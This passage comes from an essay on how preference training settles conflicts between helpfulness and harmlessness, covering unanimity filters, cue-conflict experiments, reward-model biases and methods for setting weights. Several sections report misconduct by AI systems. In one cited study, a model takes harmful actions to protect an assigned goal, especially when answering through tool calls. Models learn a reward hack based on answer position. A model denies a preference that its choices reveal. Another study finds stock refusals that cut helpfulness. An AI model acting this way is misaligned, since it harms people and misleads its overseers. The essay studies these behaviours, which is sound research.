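| 0.25 | 0.0006% | 98% |

As the noise falls, the agreed votes favour A more clearly but become much rarer. With fixed scores there are none. Most unanimity filters for language models use fixed scores, so the proof that unanimous labels reveal the sum of the rewards doesn't apply to them.

If the scorers are noisy, their noise levels need not be equal. With noise levels T₁ and T₂, the share of unanimous votes for A is

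σ(4/T₁ − 3/T₂).

Each objective's weight is one divided by its noise level. If both levels are 1, A wins 73% of the unanimous votes. If the helpfulness scorer is twice as noisy, the expression becomes σ(2 − 3), and B wins 73% of them. A developer could cause this reversal by accident, for example by taking the majority of several harmlessness votes, which would make that scorer more consistent and give harmlessness more weight.

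The economist Ng deliberately uses a similar idea in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, where Francis Edgeworth's just perceivable increment of happiness helps compare utilities between people. The smallest gain that someone can notice may be a reasonable common unit for happiness, but the smallest difference that a safety scorer can reliably detect depends on how the scorer was built and has no bearing on how much safety should count relative to helpfulness.

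## Experiments on conflicts that training left open

A model trained only on unanimous pairs can rank them all correctly by helpfulness alone, by harmlessness alone or by a mixture of the two. These rules give different rankings only on conflict pairs. Researchers have created the same situation many times, mostly outside preference training, by training a network on examples where two cues lead to the same answer and then testing it on examples where the cues disagree.

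### Images and games

The best-known early test used photographs, where an object's shape and surface texture usually indicate the same label. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which these cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the figure was 22.1%, and for three other networks it was between 17% and 43%.

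ResNet-50 was capable of using shape. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, texture no longer predicted the label, and the retrained network chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It had earlier preferred texture because it could label the original photographs well without using shape much. A forced choice between cues can hide how much a network uses both, so *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measures sensitivity to each cue separately. Its results agree with earlier findings that using both improves accuracy on ordinary images.

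In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made every cue perfectly reliable, so networks could not prefer one for being more reliable, as texture may have been in those photographs. In their training images of simple figures, each of three labels always came with its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so a network could use any one of these to get every label right. On test images that mixed the cues, all three types of network followed colour nearly 100% of the time, and this preference held across ten random initialisations. When colour was removed as a cue, the networks favoured size.

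Scimeca and colleagues explain this by noting that far more settings of a network's parameters implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. If this carries over to preference training, training on a filtered dataset would favour whichever objective is easier to detect in the text. Recognising a refusal is probably easier than checking whether a long answer is correct, which would favour harmlessness, but this is a guess.

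The simplest cue may be one the developer didn't list. In a second experiment, with photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, but none of the three fully explained their accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. In preference data, length could easily be such a cue.

Game-playing agents show the same problem with goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the relocated coin in 59.1% of levels, often just because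 it was on the way, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, again following colour rather than shape.

A few examples that separate the goals can make a large difference. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary its position over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location. There is no general figure for how many such examples are enough.

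The unanimity filter removes every comparison on which the objectives conflict. Restoring enough of them to make up 2% of the training data might be enough to settle the model's priorities. But in CoinRun the reward already determined that the coin was the right goal, whereas a developer who adds conflict pairs has to decide which response wins.

### The same design with language models

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, used the same design with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained the networks on an artificial language in which a later statement can replace an earlier one. Translated into English, a document might state three times that Ana lives in Rome and then once that she lives in Oslo. The correct answer is the latest city, which in the training data is also always the one mentioned least often.

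All 75 trained networks answered at least 99.9% of ordinary test questions correctly. Liao and Liang then edited the test documents so that the two rules gave different answers. In the example, they would keep the first "Rome" and change the other two to "Oslo". Oslo is still the latest city, but Rome is now the rarest. A network whose answer shifts towards Rome after the edit is sensitive to rarity, while one whose answer shifts towards Oslo treats repetition as evidence.

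Networks trained with the same recipe differed widely when only the random seed changed. Liao and Liang tried 25 versions of the language with three seeds each. In 13 versions, the share of documents on which the edit favoured the rare answer varied by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme case, the three shares were 10%, 48% and 98%, so the first and last runs, each taken alone, would have looked like decisive evidence for opposite conclusions. In one network, the answer that the edit favoured switched around step 12,000, long after the network had learned to look up the answer, with no change in accuracy.

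This differs from the image experiments, where every seed produced a model that relied on colour, probably because colour is much simpler than shape, while recency and rarity are closer in difficulty. The data still had some influence. Averaged over seeds, sensitivity to rarity rose from 48% of documents when the old answer appeared three times to 96% when it appeared twelve times, then fell to 88% at sixteen. If helpfulness and harmlessness are about equally easy to learn, a single training run may be very weak evidence of what the filter does.

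*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a simpler case with larger language models. The correct option in its multiple-choice training questions was always A, and the models learned to choose by position instead of content. They did the same on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, and further training on unbiased questions reversed this unevenly.

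Earlier training can also determine which of two values a model learns from the same data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on identical statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had previously been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese data, so training on ambiguous examples strengthened whichever value the model already associated with them.

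A filtered dataset could work the same way. If the reference model already tends to explain good answers by their safety, unanimous pairs may strengthen that tendency. The effect may not last, however. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used different documents and found that their influence tended to disappear after reasoning training.

### What reward models inherit

Reward models keep some of the preferences of the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models were built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and one developer had trained a reward model on each with the same preference data. The Gemma version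 gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

The pattern was similar across the ten models. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement or freedom. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, and describe the difference as "surprisingly durable". *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect, in which reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, whatever preference data they learned from.

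Comparisons of chatbot answers rarely show whether love is better than freedom, so it isn't surprising that a reward model's preference between them comes from its base model. Filtering for unanimity creates a more direct gap in the data by removing the pairs on which objectives conflict. A developer who finds that a reward model trained on unanimous pairs favours helpfulness should therefore train another on a different base model before attributing this to the filter.

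### Pairs that divide annotators

Ordinary preference datasets contain disagreement, usually between people rather than objectives. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two such datasets. Annotators disagreed substantially on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of this disagreement was not error. Length was a factor in about 40% of the disagreements they examined, and ambiguous prompts in about 20%. Only around 5% involved one response that complied and another that refused, which is the kind of case closest to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

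An ideal reward model would give nearly equal scores to two responses that divide people, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not. For one trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between the two scores was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. The gap for strong disagreement was closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for an agreed tie.

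Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small gap could identify the divided pairs. They measured how often a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 50%. The standard reward models scored between 40% and 49%. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label didn't help. It made a Bradley-Terry model less confident about all pairs, including those on which people agreed.

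Language models that act as judges pick a winner about as often when annotators disagree as when they agree. On MultiPref, one did so in 74% of divided pairs and 73% of agreed pairs. When annotators were divided between complying with a request and refusing it, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of pairs and refusal in 18%. Using such a judge to label conflict pairs would build in a preference for helpfulness that no one had chosen.

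In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) later explained why a single score hides disagreement. A Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only by a smaller gap between scores, which looks the same as two responses of nearly equal quality. A natural remedy is to give each response a mean reward and a standard deviation, which is large when people disagree about the response. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged.

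Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that it does, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response that exceeds them with probabilities 84% and 50% has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response with probabilities 69% and 50% has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, so it is more divisive. On four datasets where annotators disagreed, this method improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them.

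A developer with several objectives could use a model of this kind to flag conflict pairs that the filter excluded from training. The model would still imply a trade-off between the objectives, because its means rank every pair.

### How language models settle value conflicts

Studies of trained language models leave little doubt that the models prioritize some values over others. In 2025, Anthropic stress-tested model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. It started from a list of 3,307 values that its Claude models had expressed in use, far more detailed than a typical specification, and gave models scenarios that forced a trade-off between values. Models can resolve these conflicts differently where a specification gives no clear guidance, and the tests found many such differences.

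Others have tried to measure models' priorities. A team led by Andy Liu generated conflict scenarios to rank models' values, and another led by Mantas Mazeika fitted utilities to models' choices. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tests whether such fitted scales predict how a model resolves a new conflict. It studies one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is well behind the current frontier.

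They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each, the model could either do the harm to protect its goal or refuse and lose the goal. In separate questions, they asked which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. They then used Bradley-Terry models to place the goals on one scale and the harms on another. The scales agreed with 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons.

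A simple formula then predicted the model's choices:

log-odds of doing the harm ≈ a + b · (importance of the goal) − c · (severity of the harm).

Together, the two scales explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, although none of the comparisons behind the scales had paired a goal with a harm. Allowing a goal's importance to matter more for some harms than for others added little, so the model behaved roughly as if it traded goals against harms at a fixed rate. Fitting a separate effect for each goal and each harm raised the figure to 81%, which shows that the two scales missed a good deal of the variation.

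The rate at which the model traded one objective for another depended heavily on how the conflict was presented. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and varied only the form of the answer. They then moved the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox and varied how much the model had to work out for itself.

| Presentation of the same 94 conflicts | Harmful choice or action |
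|---|---|
| Scenario, choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| Scenario, answer in free text | 47.8% |
| Scenario, answer as a tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, facts and harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, facts shown but harmful option not stated | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model has to find the facts | 2.8% |

Going from multiple choice to free text raised the harmful share by ten percentage points, and asking for a tool call raised it by another 26. The low figure in the last row is misleading, because 84% of those runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Of the remaining runs, about one in six ended in the harmful action.

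The fictional context lowered the log-odds of a harmful choice by about 7.5 compared with a bare two-option question, with little change in how strongly the model distinguished between conflicts. By the fitted line, a conflict with a 99% chance of a harmful choice in the bare version would have about an 8% chance in the fictional scenario. The ranking of conflicts by risk stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A multiple-choice test can therefore give a rough idea of which conflicts are most dangerous, but not of how often the model will choose harm in use.

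The stated choice did predict the action in one setting, where the model first picked an option and then had to act on it. It took the harmful action 98% of the time after picking the harmful option and 3% of the time after picking the refusal. Most deployed models don't have to state a choice before acting, so this consistency may not help much in practice.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies shows that unanimity filtering gave a model its priorities. Language models go through several stages of training on many kinds of data, including data in which someone has already settled conflicts between values. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models on data that included divided pairs. The controlled experiments isolate the effect of cues that always agree, but they don't use preference pairs labelled on several objectives.

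Existing tests of filtering don't directly measure how a model ranks a helpful but risky answer against a safe but thin one. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) trained Mistral-7B on only 1,871 examples that had passed a consensus test among several evaluators. The model improved on general benchmarks of quality and instruction-following, but results for a Llama model were mixed. The experiment by Xu and colleagues that separated unanimous pairs from conflict pairs comes closer, but it reports average helpfulness and harmlessness, which also depend on how much the model learned overall.

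A direct test would start with a pool of pairs scored on both objectives. The researcher would set aside several hundred conflict pairs, matched for length, and train copies of the same model on four datasets of equal size:

1. Unanimous pairs only.
2. A random sample of all pairs, in which a coin toss decides the winner of each conflict pair.
3. Unanimous pairs plus 2% conflict pairs, all labelled in favour of harmlessness.
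4. Unanimous pairs from a pool whose poor responses are mostly risky instead of mostly cautious.

The main result would be how often training raised the probability of the more helpful response relative to the safer one in the reserved conflict pairs. This change would be measured from the reference model because the final probabilities also reflect that model's existing preferences. The first two datasets show the effect of removing conflict pairs instead of labelling them evenly. The third tests whether a few labelled conflicts are enough to determine the order, as they nearly were in CoinRun. The fourth tests whether the poor responses in the pool affect the ranking of the good ones, and in which direction. The earlier calculations gave opposite directions for free parameters and for a linear reward.

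Each dataset needs at least two base models and about ten random seeds. If models trained on unanimous pairs favour the same objective whatever their base and seed, and models trained on the random sample don't, the filter is the likely cause. If the favoured objective changes with the base model, the trained models inherited the preference from their base. If it changes with the seed, as it did for Liao and Liang, the data didn't determine which objective the models favour, and the result was due to chance.

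The researcher should also test every model on new unanimous pairs. A model that ranks these badly hasn't learned the objectives, so its choices on conflict pairs would mean little. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) runs a similar check on game agents, to confirm that agents that miss the true goal are still competent enough to pursue the wrong one.

Four datasets, two base models and ten seeds make 80 training runs. At the speed Xu and colleagues reported for 10,000 prompts on eight GPUs, all 80 would take a little over two days.

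## Measuring the implied trade-off and choosing one openly

A developer who has trained a model on unanimous pairs can estimate its implied weights, the rates at which its rankings trade one objective for another, by fitting a regression to its rankings of a few hundred held-out conflict pairs. This doesn't require 80 training runs, though finding out where the weights came from takes some retraining.

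### Estimating the weights

Unanimous pairs don't help measure the trade-off between objectives, because all positive weights rank them the same way. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) applies this idea when it selects comparisons for learning a reward. It counts a pair as informative only if some of the weights not yet ruled out rank one option higher and others rank the other higher.

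Each conflict pair therefore narrows the range. In the running example, A beats D if helpfulness has more than 25% of the weight, A beats B above 43%, and C beats D above 75%. A model that prefers B to A, A to D and D to C behaves as if helpfulness had between 25% and 43% of the weight.

Real models also respond to features that neither score captures, so their choices won't fit one range exactly. The developer should collect conflict pairs from prompts outside the training set, with gaps of many sizes, and record which response the model favours. For a reward model, that is the response with the higher reward. For a DPO model, it is the one whose probability rose more relative to the reference model. A logistic regression then estimates

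log-odds of favouring x over y = b₁ · (helpfulness gap) + b₂ · (harmlessness gap),

where each gap is x's score minus y's.

Suppose the coefficients are 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.6 for harmlessness. One point of harmlessness then counts as much as two points of helpfulness. A is 4 points more helpful than B and 3 points less harmless, so the log-odds of favouring A are 0.8 · 4 − 1.6 · 3 = −1.6, which means a 17% chance that A is preferred. In the earlier example with two prompts, X was 5 points more helpful than Y and 1 point less harmless, so the log-odds of favouring X are 2.4, a 92% chance.

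The ratio of the coefficients matters more than their size. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how models trade material payoffs against environmental benefits and equality, and notes that multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves the exchange rates unchanged. In the audit, doubling both coefficients would mean only that the model follows the scores more consistently. A ratio can become very large when its denominator is close to zero, which shares of the total weight, here 33% and 67%, avoid.

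The estimate doesn't need much data. If the helpfulness gaps are spread evenly from 1 to 6 points, the harmlessness gaps are spread evenly from 1 to 3, and the true ratio is 2, then 50 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.5, and 200 pairs narrow it to about 1.8 to 2.2.

Recording only the favoured response discards the strength of the preference. Jaipersaud and Creager kept it by fitting an ordinary linear regression to the model's log-odds, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the options. To check that both scales were needed, they also fitted each one alone. Goal importance explained 23% of the variation in held-out conflicts and harm severity 30%, while the two together explained 56%. The fit was nearly as good for goals and harms left out of the fitting. A developer can run the same checks by fitting each objective alone and by holding out whole topics.

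With log-odds, the developer can also separate what training added from what the reference model already had. Suppose the reference model's log-odds of writing one response instead of the other have coefficients of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. If training adds 0.8 to the helpfulness coefficient and 1.6 to the harmlessness coefficient, the deployed model weights the two objectives equally, at 1.8 each, even though training favoured harmlessness by two to one.

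Length can distort all of these estimates. Suppose each extra point of helpfulness comes with 40 extra words, and each extra word raises the log-odds by 0.01. Then 0.4 of the 0.8 helpfulness coefficient reflects a preference for length, and the true ratio is 4, not 2. Adding the difference in length to the regression corrects this, provided length and helpfulness don't always rise together.

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* reports that models scored worse on honesty and truthfulness after training on the UltraFeedback dataset, at every weighting, which made these objectives seem to conflict with helpfulness. But the models also began writing very long and repetitive answers, with some models averaging about 970 words. Blocking repetition raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15, so much of the apparent conflict came from the form of the answers.

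### Repeating the audit

A single ratio describes one trained model. To find out whether anything in the objectives or the data fixed it, the developer has to retrain with another response pool, score scale, random seed and reference model, and then run the audit on the same held-out pairs. An invented set of results could look like this:

| Training run | Helpfulness points that one harmlessness point outweighs |
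|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 |
| Nine other seeds | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Pool with mostly risky poor responses | 0.9 |
| Different reference model | 3.5 |

Here the seed makes little difference, but the ratio depends on the pool and the reference model. Nobody chose either of those to express a view on safety, so the ratio of 2 was an accident. A ratio that stays the same across runs is more reassuring, though it may still come from a bias they all share.

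If the harmlessness scorer grades out of twenty instead of ten, its regression coefficient halves even though the model is the same, so the developer should convert all scores to one scale before comparing ratios. Retraining on the new scale is informative only if the size of the scores affects the training set, for example through a minimum margin or a weighted gap. A filter that uses only the direction of each preference would select the same pairs on either scale.

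### What one ratio misses

A model may apply a threshold instead of trading helpfulness against harmlessness at a steady rate. For example, it might reject any response with a harmlessness score below 4 and otherwise prefer the more helpful one. This model favours B over A and X over Y, just like the model with coefficients of 0.8 and 1.6. But given responses with scores of (9, 4) and (7, 6), the threshold model favours the first, while the other favours the second with log-odds of 1.6. The held-out pairs should therefore include the same score gaps at both high and low levels of harmlessness.

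The ratio can also depend on the prompt. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the weight of each quality can be inferred only from a specific prompt and pair of responses. Sample answers from Chen and colleagues make this plausible. When asked for a sexually explicit scene, a model trained with 80% of the weight on harmlessness refused, while one trained with 50% refused but offered to write a romantic scene. When asked a harmless question about repairing a relationship, both gave the same basic advice in different tones. Fitting a separate regression for each type of prompt would show such differences, which an average over all prompts can hide.

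The measured trade-off also depends on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries, and so fits a separate utility scale for each context. Response format can matter too. In Jaipersaud and Creager's test, when the model had to call a tool instead of answering in free text, the share of answers that settled the conflict either way fell slightly, from 92% to 87%. Among those answers, the harmful share rose from 52% to 85%. An audit should use the format in which people will use the model, and separately count answers that don't settle the conflict.

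Asking a model how it weighs its objectives can't replace measuring the trade-off from its choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a model may deny valuing one country's population above another's while its choices imply that it does. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) finds that when models go from abstract questions to concrete conflicts, their priorities shift towards established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by.

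### Ways to settle a conflict pair

If the measured ratio is unacceptable, or an accident, the developer can choose how to rank conflict pairs. The main options treat A (9 for helpfulness, 3 for harmlessness) and B (5, 6) differently:

| Method | Result for A and B | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | A if helpfulness has over 43%, otherwise B | weights and units |
| Majority vote | tie | list of objectives |
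| Priority order, harmlessness first | B | order |
| Harmlessness floor of 4 for each response | B | main objective and floor |
| Tie labels | depends on the reference model and the pool | which pairs count as ties |
| Weights as input | depends on the prompt | allowed range of weights |
| Average of separate rewards | A, by 6 to 5.5 | scale of each reward |
| Presenting both sides | a new response | when to use it |

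Stated weights are the easiest method to explain, and they keep the rate of exchange steady across prompts. But *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* questions what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean, and the answer depends on the units of the scores. Some developers apply the weights by mixing separate helpfulness and safety datasets in the chosen proportions, instead of weighting two scores for the same pair. According to *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), this teaches models shortcuts, such as stock refusals that reduce helpfulness. A 60:40 mix of data may therefore not produce 60:40 weights, so models trained this way need the same audit.

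One way to state weights openly is to train a separate reward model for each objective and average their scores. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) supports training them separately, since reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness didn't consistently come close to those trained on one. However, the models trained for harmlessness did better than those trained for helpfulness on some difficult helpfulness tests, including factuality, so a reward model's name doesn't fully describe what it rewards. Shirali and colleagues think equal weights are the natural choice for types of user, because any others would count people unequally. That reason doesn't apply to objectives, and a developer who splits harmlessness into two objectives and takes a plain average doubles its weight relative to the others.

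Majority vote uses only the direction of each preference, so the objectives don't need a common unit. With two objectives it can't settle any conflict, and with more, the result depends on how finely the developer divides the list of objectives. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that standard methods can satisfy only a bare majority. If 51% of people prefer x to y, a model trained without a KL penalty always gives x, and it switches to y if support for x drops to 49%.

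Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship does this exactly by picking a voter at random and giving that voter's favourite, but pairwise results alone don't contain enough information to apply it. Suppose half the voters rank x, y, z and the other half z, y, x, so every pair splits evenly. If the first half instead ranks y, x, z and the second z, x, y, every pair still splits evenly, but y has replaced x as a favourite. A developer with scores knows each objective's favourite and could give A and B half the time each. This would be a poor safeguard, since a user who wants A could ask again.

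A priority order rules out any trade between objectives. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes its use in high-risk areas such as medicine and law. With fine-grained scores, though, a priority order would rank a response that scores 6.1 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness above one that scores 6.0 and 10. *SPA* (2025), a method that puts harmlessness first, only approximates such an order, because maximising harmlessness before turning to helpfulness is infeasible. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a more practical system, which first removes responses that violate hard constraints on matters such as privacy, deception or severe danger. It then ranks the rest by softer objectives such as helpfulness and style, though someone still has to decide where each constraint begins.

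Tie labels let the developer use conflict pairs without choosing which response is better. But a single score can't represent all the ties at once, and the labels can preserve whatever preference the reference model had. Tie labels make most sense for the few conflict pairs whose responses the developer considers equally good.

Sometimes the best response is to present both positions on a disputed moral question, or to ask what the user needs when a request is ambiguous. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* includes such responses among the options to choose from. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) argues that some conflicts may be irreducible, and leaves open whether a model should refuse, seek clarification or state its own position. Presenting both sides works for disagreements about what to believe, but not when the information itself is dangerous, because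 adding arguments against making a weapon doesn't make the instructions for making one any safer.

### Floors on secondary objectives

A developer may find it easier to say how much harmlessness is enough than how much it is worth. Multi-objective preference optimization, or MOPO, which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, builds on this idea. It maximises one main objective, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping every secondary objective above a floor. MOPO measures each objective by p(y) or q(y), the average chance that response y beats a sampled alternative. With one secondary objective, the solution has the form

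π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( (p(y) + λ·q(y))/τ ),

where p is for the main objective, q is for the secondary one, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. While the model misses the floor, training raises λ.

The formula shows that setting a floor is an indirect way to choose a weight. If we ignore the KL penalty and require a mixture of A and B to have an average harmlessness of at least 4, the most helpful mixture gives A two thirds of the time and B one third, for an average helpfulness of about 7.7. Raising the floor by one point would lower average helpfulness by 4/3 points, so the implied weight is 4/3.

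This floor applies to an average, so the model can still give A, which scores only 3, as long as B raises the average enough. A floor of 4 on each response would rule out A. For severe harms, the developer probably wants a floor on each response.

Choosing the floor is also hard, because no model can meet a floor that is too high, and one that is too low has no effect. In practice, MOPO resets each floor during training to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. This keeps the floor within reach, but it limits losses relative to that version instead of enforcing a fixed safety standard. MOPO also compares a pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective with its floor, because an estimate from limited data may be too high.

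The case for MOPO begins with a toy experiment in which prompts x and responses y are numbers between 0 and 1. There are two pairs of rewards:

| | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | e^x + √y − y | −sin x − y² |
| Set B | (x + y)² | log((1 + x)/(1 + y)) |

In set A, the first objective is highest at y = 0.25 and the second at y = 0, so the responses between those two values are undominated. In set B, the first objective always rises with y and the second always falls, so they conflict on every pair, and a unanimity filter would leave no training data if the labels were exact. The experiment had agreeing pairs in set B only because the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model.

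DPO missed much of the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, whether it was trained on the agreeing pairs, on either objective alone or on a weighted sum. Maximising one reward with a floor on the other came close to the front. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* attributes the failure of the agreeing pairs to their sparse and biased signal. The result of Shirali and colleagues allows a more exact prediction because agreed votes with this kind of noise reveal the sum of the rewards. For every prompt, that sum is highest at about y = 0.15 in set A and at y = 1 in set B. In set B, y = 1 is the best response for the first objective and the worst for the second.

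A policy has one average score on each objective, so it can reach at most one point on the front, and missing the rest isn't a defect in itself. The method with floors covers more of the front because each floor produces a different policy. For a single model, it matters whether its point lies on the front and whether anybody chose that point.

The language model experiments address the first of these. The table gives average rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

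| Starting model | DPO on agreeing pairs | Weighted DPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO scored better on both objectives than DPO trained only on agreeing pairs, here and with the two other models tested, so the models trained on filtered data were below the Pareto front. Some of the gap may arise because filtering left fewer distinct pairs. But weighted DPO used all the pairs and did about as badly, so discarding conflict pairs can't be the whole explanation.

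### Training one model for many weightings

A developer can train a model that accepts the weights as part of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", instead of choosing one point on the front. The developer must then choose which weightings to train on. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found that no fixed choice worked for every pair of objectives. Training mostly on nearly equal weights was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it produced almost no range of trade-offs for humour and helpfulness, where training near the extremes worked better.

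MAESTRO adjusts the weightings during training. In each round, the model answers a small batch of prompts under randomly drawn weights. MAESTRO then shifts the distribution of weights towards those with the lowest weighted reward, and trains the model on weights drawn from the new distribution. When shifting the distribution, it replaces each reward with its approximate rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate. The model still trains on the raw rewards, so the meaning of "50% helpful" still depends on their units.

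When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the trained model gave a plain list with all the weight on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences with equal weights, and refused with all the weight on harmlessness. Training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models, one for each weighting, and about 19 for methods that merge specialised models. MAESTRO matched or beat the eleven separate models on the assistant tasks. It still scored higher than the other methods when Lee and colleagues evaluated its answers with reward models not used in training.

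Some objectives don't need adjustable weights, so *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* recommends measuring the conflict rate first. In HelpSteer, correctness and helpfulness conflict on only 3% of pairs, and every weighting improved both. Concision and helpfulness conflict on 77% of pairs, and the weights produced a clear trade-off. To avoid training a separate model for every weighting, the paper also tested using the nearest model already trained and merging the two neighbouring models. Neither method consistently matched a model trained for the exact weights.

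Putting the weights in the prompt also lets whoever writes the prompt choose the trade-off. This is reasonable for humour or length, because the user bears the consequences. But a user who asks for 0% harmlessness may put other people at risk. The developer therefore has to limit the range of weights, and choosing that limit means deciding how much harmlessness is worth.

### Who has the authority to choose

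The strongest reason to leave conflict pairs out of training is that nobody may have the right to settle them. A company that gives harmlessness twice the weight of helpfulness decides how much usefulness millions of people give up to protect others, and few of those millions had any say. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* points out that centuries of moral philosophy have produced no agreed answer to many of these conflicts. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question rather than purely a technical one".

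Training sets the weights on the objectives even if the developer doesn't choose them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues similarly that pooling comparisons from many people doesn't produce a neutral human preference, because the result depends on how the developer sampled the pairs, modelled the labels and chose the loss. DPO has the same problem, since it doesn't specify whose preferences count. Without the conflict pairs, the weights come from the response pool, the reference model or the random seed, and none of these is a more legitimate source than the developer's own choice.

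Doubts about the developer's authority are a better argument for changing who decides. A regulator or a panel of affected people could set the weights, or at least the floors. Until such a body exists, the developer can choose provisional weights and publish them with its reasons and the ratio measured in the trained model. People who think the weights are wrong would then know what to object to.
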